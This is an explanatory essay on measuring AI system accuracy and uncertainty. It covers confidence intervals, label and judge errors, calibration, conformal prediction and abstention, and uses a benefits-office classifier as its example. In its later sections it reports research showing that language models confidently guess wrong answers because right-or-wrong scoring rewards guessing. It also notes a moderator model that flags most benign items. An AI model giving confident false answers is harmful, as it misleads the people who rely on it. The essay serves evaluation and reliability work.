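The 1.2-point standard error also assumes that each file is independent of the rest. Suppose instead that the vendor collected its 500 files from 50 advice centres, ten from each, and that each centre has its own scanner and habits. If the system misreads one file from a centre, it is more likely to misread the others. The *design effect* measures how much this inflates the variance. For groups of *m* files whose results have a correlation of *ρ*:

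design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 2.8, rising from 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points, and the interval widens to about 88% to 96%. The 500 files give an estimate as precise as 179 independent files would.

A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. MGSM is a benchmark of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. In Miller's results, allowing for the grouping of translations of the same problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which by the formula above implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage of text, the standard error tripled. Medical images have the same problem when several come from one patient. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest splitting such data by patient, so that a test measures performance on new patients rather than on new images of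 patients in the training data. A bootstrap must also account for the groups, which the Python library *evalci* (2026) does by resampling whole groups instead of single items.

### Rare cases and small groups of people

A test that copied the office's real mix of files would measure recall much less reliably than the vendor's half-and-half set. Among 500 randomly chosen applications, only about 25 would be incomplete. If the system caught 23 of them, its recall would again be 92%, but with a Wilson interval from 75% to 98%. Including extra incomplete files is a sound way to measure recall, provided the vendor doesn't present the resulting precision as what the office would see. A later section explains how to reweight such results to a local mix of cases.

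Small groups cause the same difficulty. If one applicant in ten writes in a second language, the vendor's 250 incomplete files include about 25 from this group, and the interval is again 75% to 98%. A test of that size could easily miss a ten-point gap between them and other applicants, so "no significant difference" would be weak evidence of equal treatment. The shortage is worse for groups defined by more than one characteristic. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can have the right proportions of each sex and each ethnicity and still provide little evidence about, for example, black women.

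The more groups an evaluator reports, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses the true value by chance. With separate 95% intervals for ten independent groups, that chance is about 40%. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) makes the same point about separate intervals for recall and the false positive rate, which may each be valid without being jointly reliable. It calls for reporting both rates for every group, along with the number of cases behind them. The case counts matter most here because they show readers when a group's recall is based on only 25 files.

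### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

An interval is only meaningful if the evaluator has decided what the score estimates. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two possibilities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, while *generalised accuracy* is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

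If the vendor's system always gives the same output for the same file, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 92%, with no margin of error. The uncertainty of 1.2 points applies to its generalised accuracy, which is the figure the office needs because it will never process the vendor's 500 files. Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the specific questions in the benchmark matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public.

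Language models complicate this because they can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often run each question several times. Let *B* be the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and *W* the average variance between repeated answers to one question. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

- for benchmark accuracy: *W* / (*nK*)
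- for generalised accuracy: *B* / *n* + *W* / (*nK*)

Running each question more times reduces only the part of the variance that contains *W*. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Running each question twice then cuts the variance of generalised accuracy by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. To reduce it further, the evaluator needs more questions. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to make the results steadier. This changes the model's behaviour, and in another of his examples it triples the variance that extra runs can't remove.

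The formulas show why an evaluator can establish that one model is better than another on one measure but not on the other. Suppose two models answer 200 questions ten times each under Miller's assumptions, their success rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, and one scores 3 points higher. The margin of error on the gap in benchmark accuracy is about 2.5 points, so the higher-scoring model is better on these 200 questions. For generalised accuracy the margin is about 4.7 points, because the other model might have scored higher on a different 200 questions. Unlimited runs would reduce this margin only to 4.0 points. To establish a 3-point lead in generalised accuracy, the evaluator would need about 500 questions.

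Besides simple averages, Keller and colleagues test a *generalised linear mixed model*, a type of regression long used in other fields. In its simplest form, it treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The regression estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the answers and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. For example, if a model's ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 1, the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly.

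They tried the methods on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the methods gave similar scores on GPQA-Diamond but different margins of error. The usual interval, calculated from the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, was too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation between questions, which doesn't matter when the questions are fixed. It was valid for generalised accuracy, but repeated runs gave a narrower interval, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

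Evaluators can also use the mixed model to learn about the benchmark. Models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, they were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic task, results varied less between questions and more between repeated answers to the same question. An evaluator with money for more tests would probably gain most by adding new questions to the table task and running the logic task more times. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted how hard the questions were for the models.

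The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, though evaluators can check some against the data. Arawjo notes that the report covers only right-or-wrong scoring, and that Keller and colleagues regard very small benchmarks as a problem for any method of this kind. A more important limit for a buyer is that generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the vendor's files are all clean scans, its generalised accuracy applies only to clean scans, however careful the calculation.

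### Comparing two systems

Suppose a rival vendor's system gets 470 of the same 500 files right (94%), against 460 for the original. Because both systems were tested on the same files, the evaluator can compare them file by file. Suppose both were right on 458 files and both wrong on 28. Of the 14 files on which they disagreed, the rival got 12 right and the original got 2. The margin of error on the 2-point difference is then 1.5 points, so the rival's lead is unlikely to be luck. Treating the two scores as separate experiments would give a margin of 3.2 points, and the systems would look tied.

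Pairing works because the same items tend to be hard for different systems, so much of the luck in choosing the items cancels out. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. When two models score around 50%, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Vendors rarely publish results item by item, so a buyer who wants a paired comparison should ask for those results or run both systems on the same files. Someone who compares eight systems has 28 pairs to test. One or two pairs will probably look significant by chance even if all eight systems are equally good, so the analysis should correct for the number of tests.

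### Variation that more test items can't remove

Evaluators of language models often use another model, an *AI judge*, to grade the answers, and a different judge can give a different score. In Messing's analysis of 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Ignoring choices such as which judge to use made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in the paper's safety and political-ideology examples. Adding test items makes this worse, because the reported interval shrinks while the error due to the judge stays the same. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

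The main problem is sometimes the choice of questions rather than the judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with a fixed answer key, Messing found that the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for under 3%. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything that might matter, to show where extra spending would help.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, results also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and scored the reliability of their rankings from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding any number of similar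 tasks would have raised these scores by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark used so few scaffolds. A buyer can therefore put some trust in a finished product's ranking on such tasks, but much less in a claim that its model would still rank first in the buyer's own scaffold.

### Errors in the answer key and in the grading

All these calculations assume the ground-truth labels are correct. If the caseworkers who labelled the vendor's files got 4% of them wrong, a perfect system would score only 96%. If the system's own mistakes were unrelated to theirs, its measured 92% would mean a true accuracy of nearly 96%. But a system trained on labels from the same caseworkers may have learned to repeat their mistakes, in which case 92% overstates its accuracy.

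That has happened with RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for classifying scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, yet one published accuracy is 98.8%. A model with that accuracy disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of pages, so it must be reproducing most of the errors.

Errors in a benchmark or its grading can also hide good performance. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded answers to physics benchmarks. On benchmarks drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 audited cases to faults in the questions, answer keys or grading, and only four to the models. After they removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, scores rose by an average of 46 percentage points. A confidence interval of two or three points around the original scores would have been badly misleading. The corrected scores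 cover only the remaining questions, so they are not directly comparable with the originals, but the change in questions is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because so few of the audited cases were model errors.

Strict automatic graders often overstate a system's errors. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) covers benchmarks in which models give short answers to questions about images. On one of them, ST-VQA, an AI judge accepted 28% to 48% of the answers that the official grader had counted as errors. Correcting for this hardly changed the ranking of the four models, but it raised their scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. The unchanged ranking is little help to a developer who has to find and log errors, because up to half the entries in the error log would be the grader's mistakes.

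Checking every label by hand takes a lot of work, so it helps to identify the ones most likely to be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, and flags items whose labels look suspect. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. An evaluator should still check a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many errors the method missed.

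AI judges need a correction of their own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two rates: how often it accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. Take a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones. A system that is really 60% accurate will score 69% (0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 30%), and one that is 70% accurate will score 75.5%. The judge inflates both scores and shrinks the gap between them. An evaluator who has measured the two rates on answers that people also graded can work backwards:

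true accuracy = (judge's score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For the 69% score, this gives (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 60%. The measured rates are estimates, so the interval has to include their uncertainty too. The rates may also differ between systems, for instance if the judge is more lenient towards one system's style. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against using one set of human-graded answers to correct several models' scores without evidence that the judge treats the models alike.

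*Prediction-powered inference* is an alternative that works for ratings as well as right-or-wrong grades. Suppose a judge passes 83% of 2,000 answers. On a random 200 of them, people pass 78% and the judge passes 84%. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high, so subtracting 6 points from 83% gives a corrected estimate of 77%. The 200 must be a random sample, because otherwise the measured bias may not apply to the rest.

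Researchers often skip the correction when the judge agrees well with people, but Arawjo found that high agreement doesn't make this safe. In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, for several measures, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". An agreement score averages over all the answers, so it can be high even if the judge slightly but consistently favours one system, perhaps because that system writes longer answers. In a large enough test, that slight preference produces a statistically significant difference between the systems.

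### Deciding what score is good enough

The last of the four choices is the acceptance threshold, the score a system must reach before anyone uses it. Human performance is an obvious standard, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that means the average person or the best, and whether the system has to do better on every metric or only on some. They argue that the answer depends on the system's role. Melanoma software that replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist should outperform dermatologists. If it only gives general practitioners a second opinion on patients who would otherwise have had no specialist check, a lower score may be enough. When a system does something nobody did before, there is no human score to compare it with, so the developers have to decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

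They also ask how the threshold should take account of measurement uncertainty. Suppose the office requires 90% accuracy on files like the vendor's. The score of 92% passes, but the interval starts at 89.6%, so the test has not ruled out a true accuracy below 90%. If the office accepts the score anyway, applicants bear the risk that the vendor was lucky with its files. If it requires the whole interval to lie above 90%, the vendor bears the cost of a larger test. Requiring the larger test seems fairer for benefits that people need to pay their rent. A score of 92% on about 710 independent files would be enough to pass, but a system whose true accuracy is 92% will often score a little lower by chance. For an 80% chance of passing, the vendor would need about 1,450 files, or 2.8 times as many if they came in the groups of ten described above.

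## Getting a system to report its own uncertainty

To know which of the month's 1,220 flags to doubt, a caseworker needs a confidence figure for each one, in line with the ACM's principles. The system's passing a test of 1,450 files doesn't provide these figures. Developers have several ways to produce them, but most of the work is in finding out whether they can be trusted.

### Checking confidence against results

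A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as:

P(output is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

If a system is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A finite test can only estimate calibration, so evaluators sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few answers.

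*Expected calibration error* (ECE) weights each bin's gap by its share of the answers. With *n_b* of the *n* answers in bin *b*:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy in *b* − average confidence in *b*|

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers. It gives 600 of them at 95% confidence, and 85% of those are right. It gives the other 400 at 60% confidence, and 55% of those are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. In this example, the system's confidence is too high in both groups, by an average of 8 percentage points per answer.

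A system's confidence figures can have a calibration error of zero and still be useless. The system above got 730 of its 1,000 answers right. A rival that also gets 730 right and attaches "73%" to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but nobody could use its figures to decide which answers to check. The *Brier score* distinguishes the two systems. *RL-ARC* (2026) defines it as the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better.

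| Confidence figures | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60%, as above | 0.08 | 0.183 |
| 73% for every answer | 0 | 0.197 |
| 85% and 55%, the true rates | 0 | 0.176 |

The overconfident system gets a better Brier score than the uninformative one because it separates better answers from worse ones. Correcting its overconfidence improves the score by only 0.007, a third of what the separation contributes. Since the Brier score also depends on the system's accuracy, evaluators should report it alongside the calibration error, not instead of it.

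Small tests exaggerate calibration error. In a bin of 20 answers at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated system's accuracy will typically be about 7 points off by chance. Averages can also hide a group of cases for which the confidence is badly miscalibrated. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of the benign items. Its calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones.

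### Model probabilities and temperature scaling

Most classifiers compute a probability for each possible answer, and the developer can use the highest one as the confidence. Language models compute a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "A", the developer can use its probability as the confidence.

A system's raw confidence figures are usually too high. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of 1990s design with a 110-layer one. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, training can only lower the loss further by pushing the confidence up. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining,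 when they learn to predict text, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning then make their calibration worse.

*Temperature scaling* is the usual repair:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Convert each confidence *p* to log-odds, *z* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and divide by a number *T*, the temperature.
3. Convert back, which for two possible answers gives 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)).
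4. Choose the *T* that makes the observed right and wrong answers most probable.
5. Measure calibration on a further set of labelled cases.

For the system with 1,000 answers, the best temperature is about 1.7. It lowers a confidence of 95% to 85% and one of 60% to 56%, and the calibration error drops from 0.08 to less than 0.01. Real models can need much higher temperatures. All six of Hu's models were overconfident, and their best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, a raw confidence of 99.9% becomes 68%. Scaling cut the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

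Temperature scaling did not change any decisions or the order in which the confidence figures ranked the items. A moderator that flags too many harmless posts still flags them afterwards, but with lower confidence. The method also needs the system's probabilities and labelled cases from the same source as the cases in use. Some vendors withhold the probabilities, and Hu could not get them for gpt-5.4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. Free-text answers are also a problem, because a true sentence may have a low probability merely because there are many other ways to phrase it. For a classifier whose probabilities the developer can read, temperature scaling is still the obvious method to try first, because it takes almost no extra work.

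### Asking the model for a figure

A developer who can't see a model's probabilities can ask it to state its confidence in its answer, as a number or in words. To interpret a word such as "probably", the developer has to count how often answers containing it are right.

When Hu asked for a confidence from 1 to 10 alongside each decision, the stated figure was better calibrated than the raw token probability for all six models. But for all six, the token probability was better at ranking wrong decisions below correct ones, perhaps because a ten-point scale leaves many items tied.

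Developers can also apply temperature scaling to stated confidence figures, using the formula above. A stated 100% stays at 100% whatever the temperature, so they have to cap figures below 100% first. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) tried this and concluded that recalibrating doesn't necessarily help a system choose which questions to answer. That choice depends on how the questions rank by confidence.

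### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic entropy* deals with this by comparing meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that it can detect some of a model's false answers. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out a simple version:

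1. Sample *K* answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model usually judges.
3. Let *p_k* be the share of answers in group *k*, and compute *H* = −Σ *p_k* log *p_k*.

If ten answers all mean the same, *H* is 0. If seven mean one thing, two another and one a third, it is 0.80. If all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30, the maximum. The developer still needs labelled cases to learn how often answers with an entropy of 0.80 are wrong, because these values aren't probabilities. Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, although *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that trains probes to provide a similar signal with little compute.

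A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Semantic entropy is meant to catch *confabulations*, wrong answers that vary from one attempt to the next. If the benefits system misreads the same stamp in the same way every time, its entropy is zero. Such errors are common. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave word-for-word identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations (plausible but false answers). *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counted answers as the same if they had the same meaning. Between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had an entropy of zero, depending on the data set. The 99% was for summaries of financial documents.

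Token probabilities can help catch some of the errors that entropy misses. Among those zero-entropy cases, typical token uncertainty was higher for false answers than for correct ones on six of the seven data sets. But 21% to 56% of the false answers had less token uncertainty than the typical correct answer. A developer who can obtain both signals should use both and still expect to miss confident, consistent errors.

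### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of answers instead of a confidence figure, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the benefits office wants software to identify what kind of document each scan shows, and will accept a 10% error rate. The developer sets aside 999 labelled scans and proceeds as follows:

1. For each scan, compute a score for how badly the true answer fits the model's output. One simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer.
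2. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. In general, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − error target), rounded up, which here is 1,000 × 0.9.
4. For a new scan, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every document type the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model rates a scan 70% payslip, 20% bank statement and 10% tenancy agreement, the set is "payslip or bank statement".

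The proof ranks the new scan's score among those of the 999 old scans. If the order of the 1,000 scans carries no information, a condition called *exchangeability*, the new scan's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900, and whenever it is, the set contains the right answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the guarantee holds even for an extremely poor model and a small sample. But a poor model produces larger sets, which may list nearly every document type and so be useless to the office.

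The 90% is an average over cases. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) contrasts it with the stronger guarantee of 90% for each kind of case, which the standard method doesn't provide. If 80% of the scans are typed and 20% handwritten, the prediction sets could contain the right answer for 95% of the typed scans and only 70% of the handwritten ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%. Calibrating separately on handwritten scans would fix this if the developer has enough of them. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A particular set of 999 scans will usually give a long-run rate between 88% and 92%.

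The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. If the office changes its scanners, new scans no longer resemble the 999, and the sets may contain the right answer far less than 90% of the time without any sign of a problem. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee for data that aren't exchangeable, in which the promised rate drops by a slack term. With a slack of 5 points, 90% becomes 85%. The office would need to bound that slack, which it can rarely do after an unexpected change.

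### Leaving the doubtful cases to people

All these methods let a system *abstain*, either by passing a case to a person or by answering "I don't know". The share of cases it still handles is its *coverage*. Reducing coverage should lower the error rate on the remaining cases. In the example with 1,000 answers, handing over the 400 at 60% confidence reduces coverage to 60% and the system's error rate from 27% to 15%. The system that gives every answer 73% confidence can't do this, because its scores don't distinguish between cases.

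How much to hand over depends on costs. If a caseworker's check costs £5 and reliably catches an error that would cost £50, checking pays whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, so the system should abstain below 90% confidence. That cut-off relies on calibration. The benefit of abstaining relies on ranking, and Hu's results show how far the two can diverge:

| Model | Calibration error | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
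|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |

Qwen and OLMo have nearly the same calibration error. But sending the less confident half of cases to reviewers cuts the error rate on the rest by two-thirds for Qwen and by less than a quarter for OLMo. A buyer who plans to have staff review doubtful cases should therefore ask for the error rate on the unreviewed cases, based on the share of cases staff can review.

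### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Language models often answer when they would do better to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces hallucinations partly to pretraining. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that a newly pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But OpenAI's summary of the research, which has the same title, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

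The researchers argue that models rarely say "I don't know" because of how they are scored. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers select and tune models by these scores, which favors models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but may still rate "I don't know" below a reasonable answer with factual errors.

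The effect is clear in results that Kalai and colleagues added to the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong, because GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions. When both models were told to always guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from declining questions.

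Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. The system is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A mistake loses 9 points at a threshold of 90% and 3 points at 75% (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2).

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering, right-or-wrong scoring | Average score for answering, 9-point penalty |
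|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A test can penalize wrong answers so that answering scores better than abstaining only when the model is more than 90% confident. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that established benchmarks adopt such rules, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if the headline scores kept rewarding guesses. Stating the penalty in the test also matters, because a single model could then in principle do best at every threshold instead of suiting only one level of caution.

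The *Nature* version tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard looked harmful under ordinary scoring, with Grok 4's accuracy falling from 49% to 36%, but Grok 4's score with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer would have risen from 0.02 to 0.21. When the scoring rules were stated in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

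#### Objections and replies

The *Nature* version concedes that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so the new tests would be less like real use. This is a fair point about chatbots, but it matters less for a product like the benefits system, whose developer knows roughly how much harm an error does and can put a threshold in the standing instructions. Sorting every response into right, wrong or "I don't know" is also crude, as the authors accept. It ignores how bad an error is and has no category for a hedged answer such as "some time in autumn", which may be what the user needs.

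Their own results raise a more serious doubt, because the four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but still far too little. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. Telling a model the penalty evidently doesn't give it a good estimate of its chances of being right. These results don't refute the argument about incentives, which concerns what developers build over several years and can't be settled by a test of finished models. *I-CALM* (2026) takes up the shorter-term question of how to encourage abstention without retraining the model.

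Other researchers also doubted that training could produce the behaviour. Wu and colleagues put randomly chosen thresholds in the training questions and applied the matching penalties, but the trained model made about as many errors whatever the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every level of caution. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, blame the training method instead. It had the model answer each question several times, then measured how far each answer's reward was from the group's average, in standard deviations. If half the answers in a group are right, dividing by the standard deviation gives the right ones +1 and the wrong ones −1 whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

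He and colleagues dropped that division and shrank the rewards at high thresholds, where enormous penalties would otherwise dominate training. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from declining 19% of questions to declining 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%. This answers the claim that one model can't adjust to different thresholds. But a user who asked for 90% accuracy would have got 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks, so the threshold doesn't guarantee that level of accuracy.

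### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Other work since 2025 trains models to state a numerical confidence in each answer. This needs a *proper scoring rule*, under which a model does best on average by stating the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the penalty were the gap between confidence and outcome, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would teach overconfidence. If the penalty is the squared gap, as in the Brier score, stating 70% has the lower average penalty, 0.21 compared with 0.30.

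Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for both accuracy and calibration by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) summarises their proof that, for a certain class of scoring rules, this method favours answers that are both as accurate as possible and calibrated. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to fine-tuning, and Stangel and colleagues use a betting game in which a confident wrong answer loses heavily. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies that game to medical diagnosis, where it is attractive because training requires only a record of which diagnoses were right, not examples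 of correct confidence figures.

These proofs describe an ideal outcome of training, which actual training may not reach. A model trained to report its confidence may also still answer every question, so the developer has to choose a confidence cut-off. He and colleagues compared their threshold method with the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* on two models. Calibration was similar on the smaller model, and their own method produced less overconfidence on the larger one.

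A single confidence figure for a page-long response is of limited use if the only error is one false date. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the training to individual claims, so that the model can mark the doubtful ones. A caseworker reading a summary of someone's file would find those marks far more useful than "82% confident" at the bottom.

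### How well leading models do now

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual questions that takes off a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, found then that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but three Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

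Models have improved a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Scores on this version aren't comparable with the old ones because it leaves out questions that had become too easy, but removing them makes high scores harder to get.

Most of Fable's lead comes from knowing more. Its two figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. The benchmark's *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which is more than half for Fable. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, 8%, which shows that a model can do well on this measure by declining most questions. Neither the benchmark score nor the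 hallucination rate is enough by itself.

The 1-point penalty also suits only users who want a guess whenever the system is more than 50% confident. With a 9-point penalty, Fable's answers would score about −29, worse than declining every question. Fable might have answered fewer questions if the instructions had stated that penalty, but a buyer for whom errors are very harmful can't assume that it would, and should run the test with a penalty that reflects the harm.

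### Whether a confidence figure helps people decide

Guo and colleagues recommend calibrated confidence partly because they assume people have a natural intuition for probabilities, which experiments only partly support. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people use an AI's prediction to help them judge whether someone's income was above a certain level. Those who also saw the AI's confidence relied on its prediction more when confidence was high and less when it was low, as they should, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. A low figure leads people to use their own judgement, which helps only if they know something the system doesn't.

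Caseworkers often have information the system lacks, since they can phone the applicant. A useful trial would therefore involve the people who will use the system and give them the information they normally have.

Expressing uncertainty in words can help more than giving a number. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave medical questions to 404 people, some of whom saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

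A system can also convey its uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. One likely reason is that conformal sets vary in length, so readers can tell from a long one that the case is hard.

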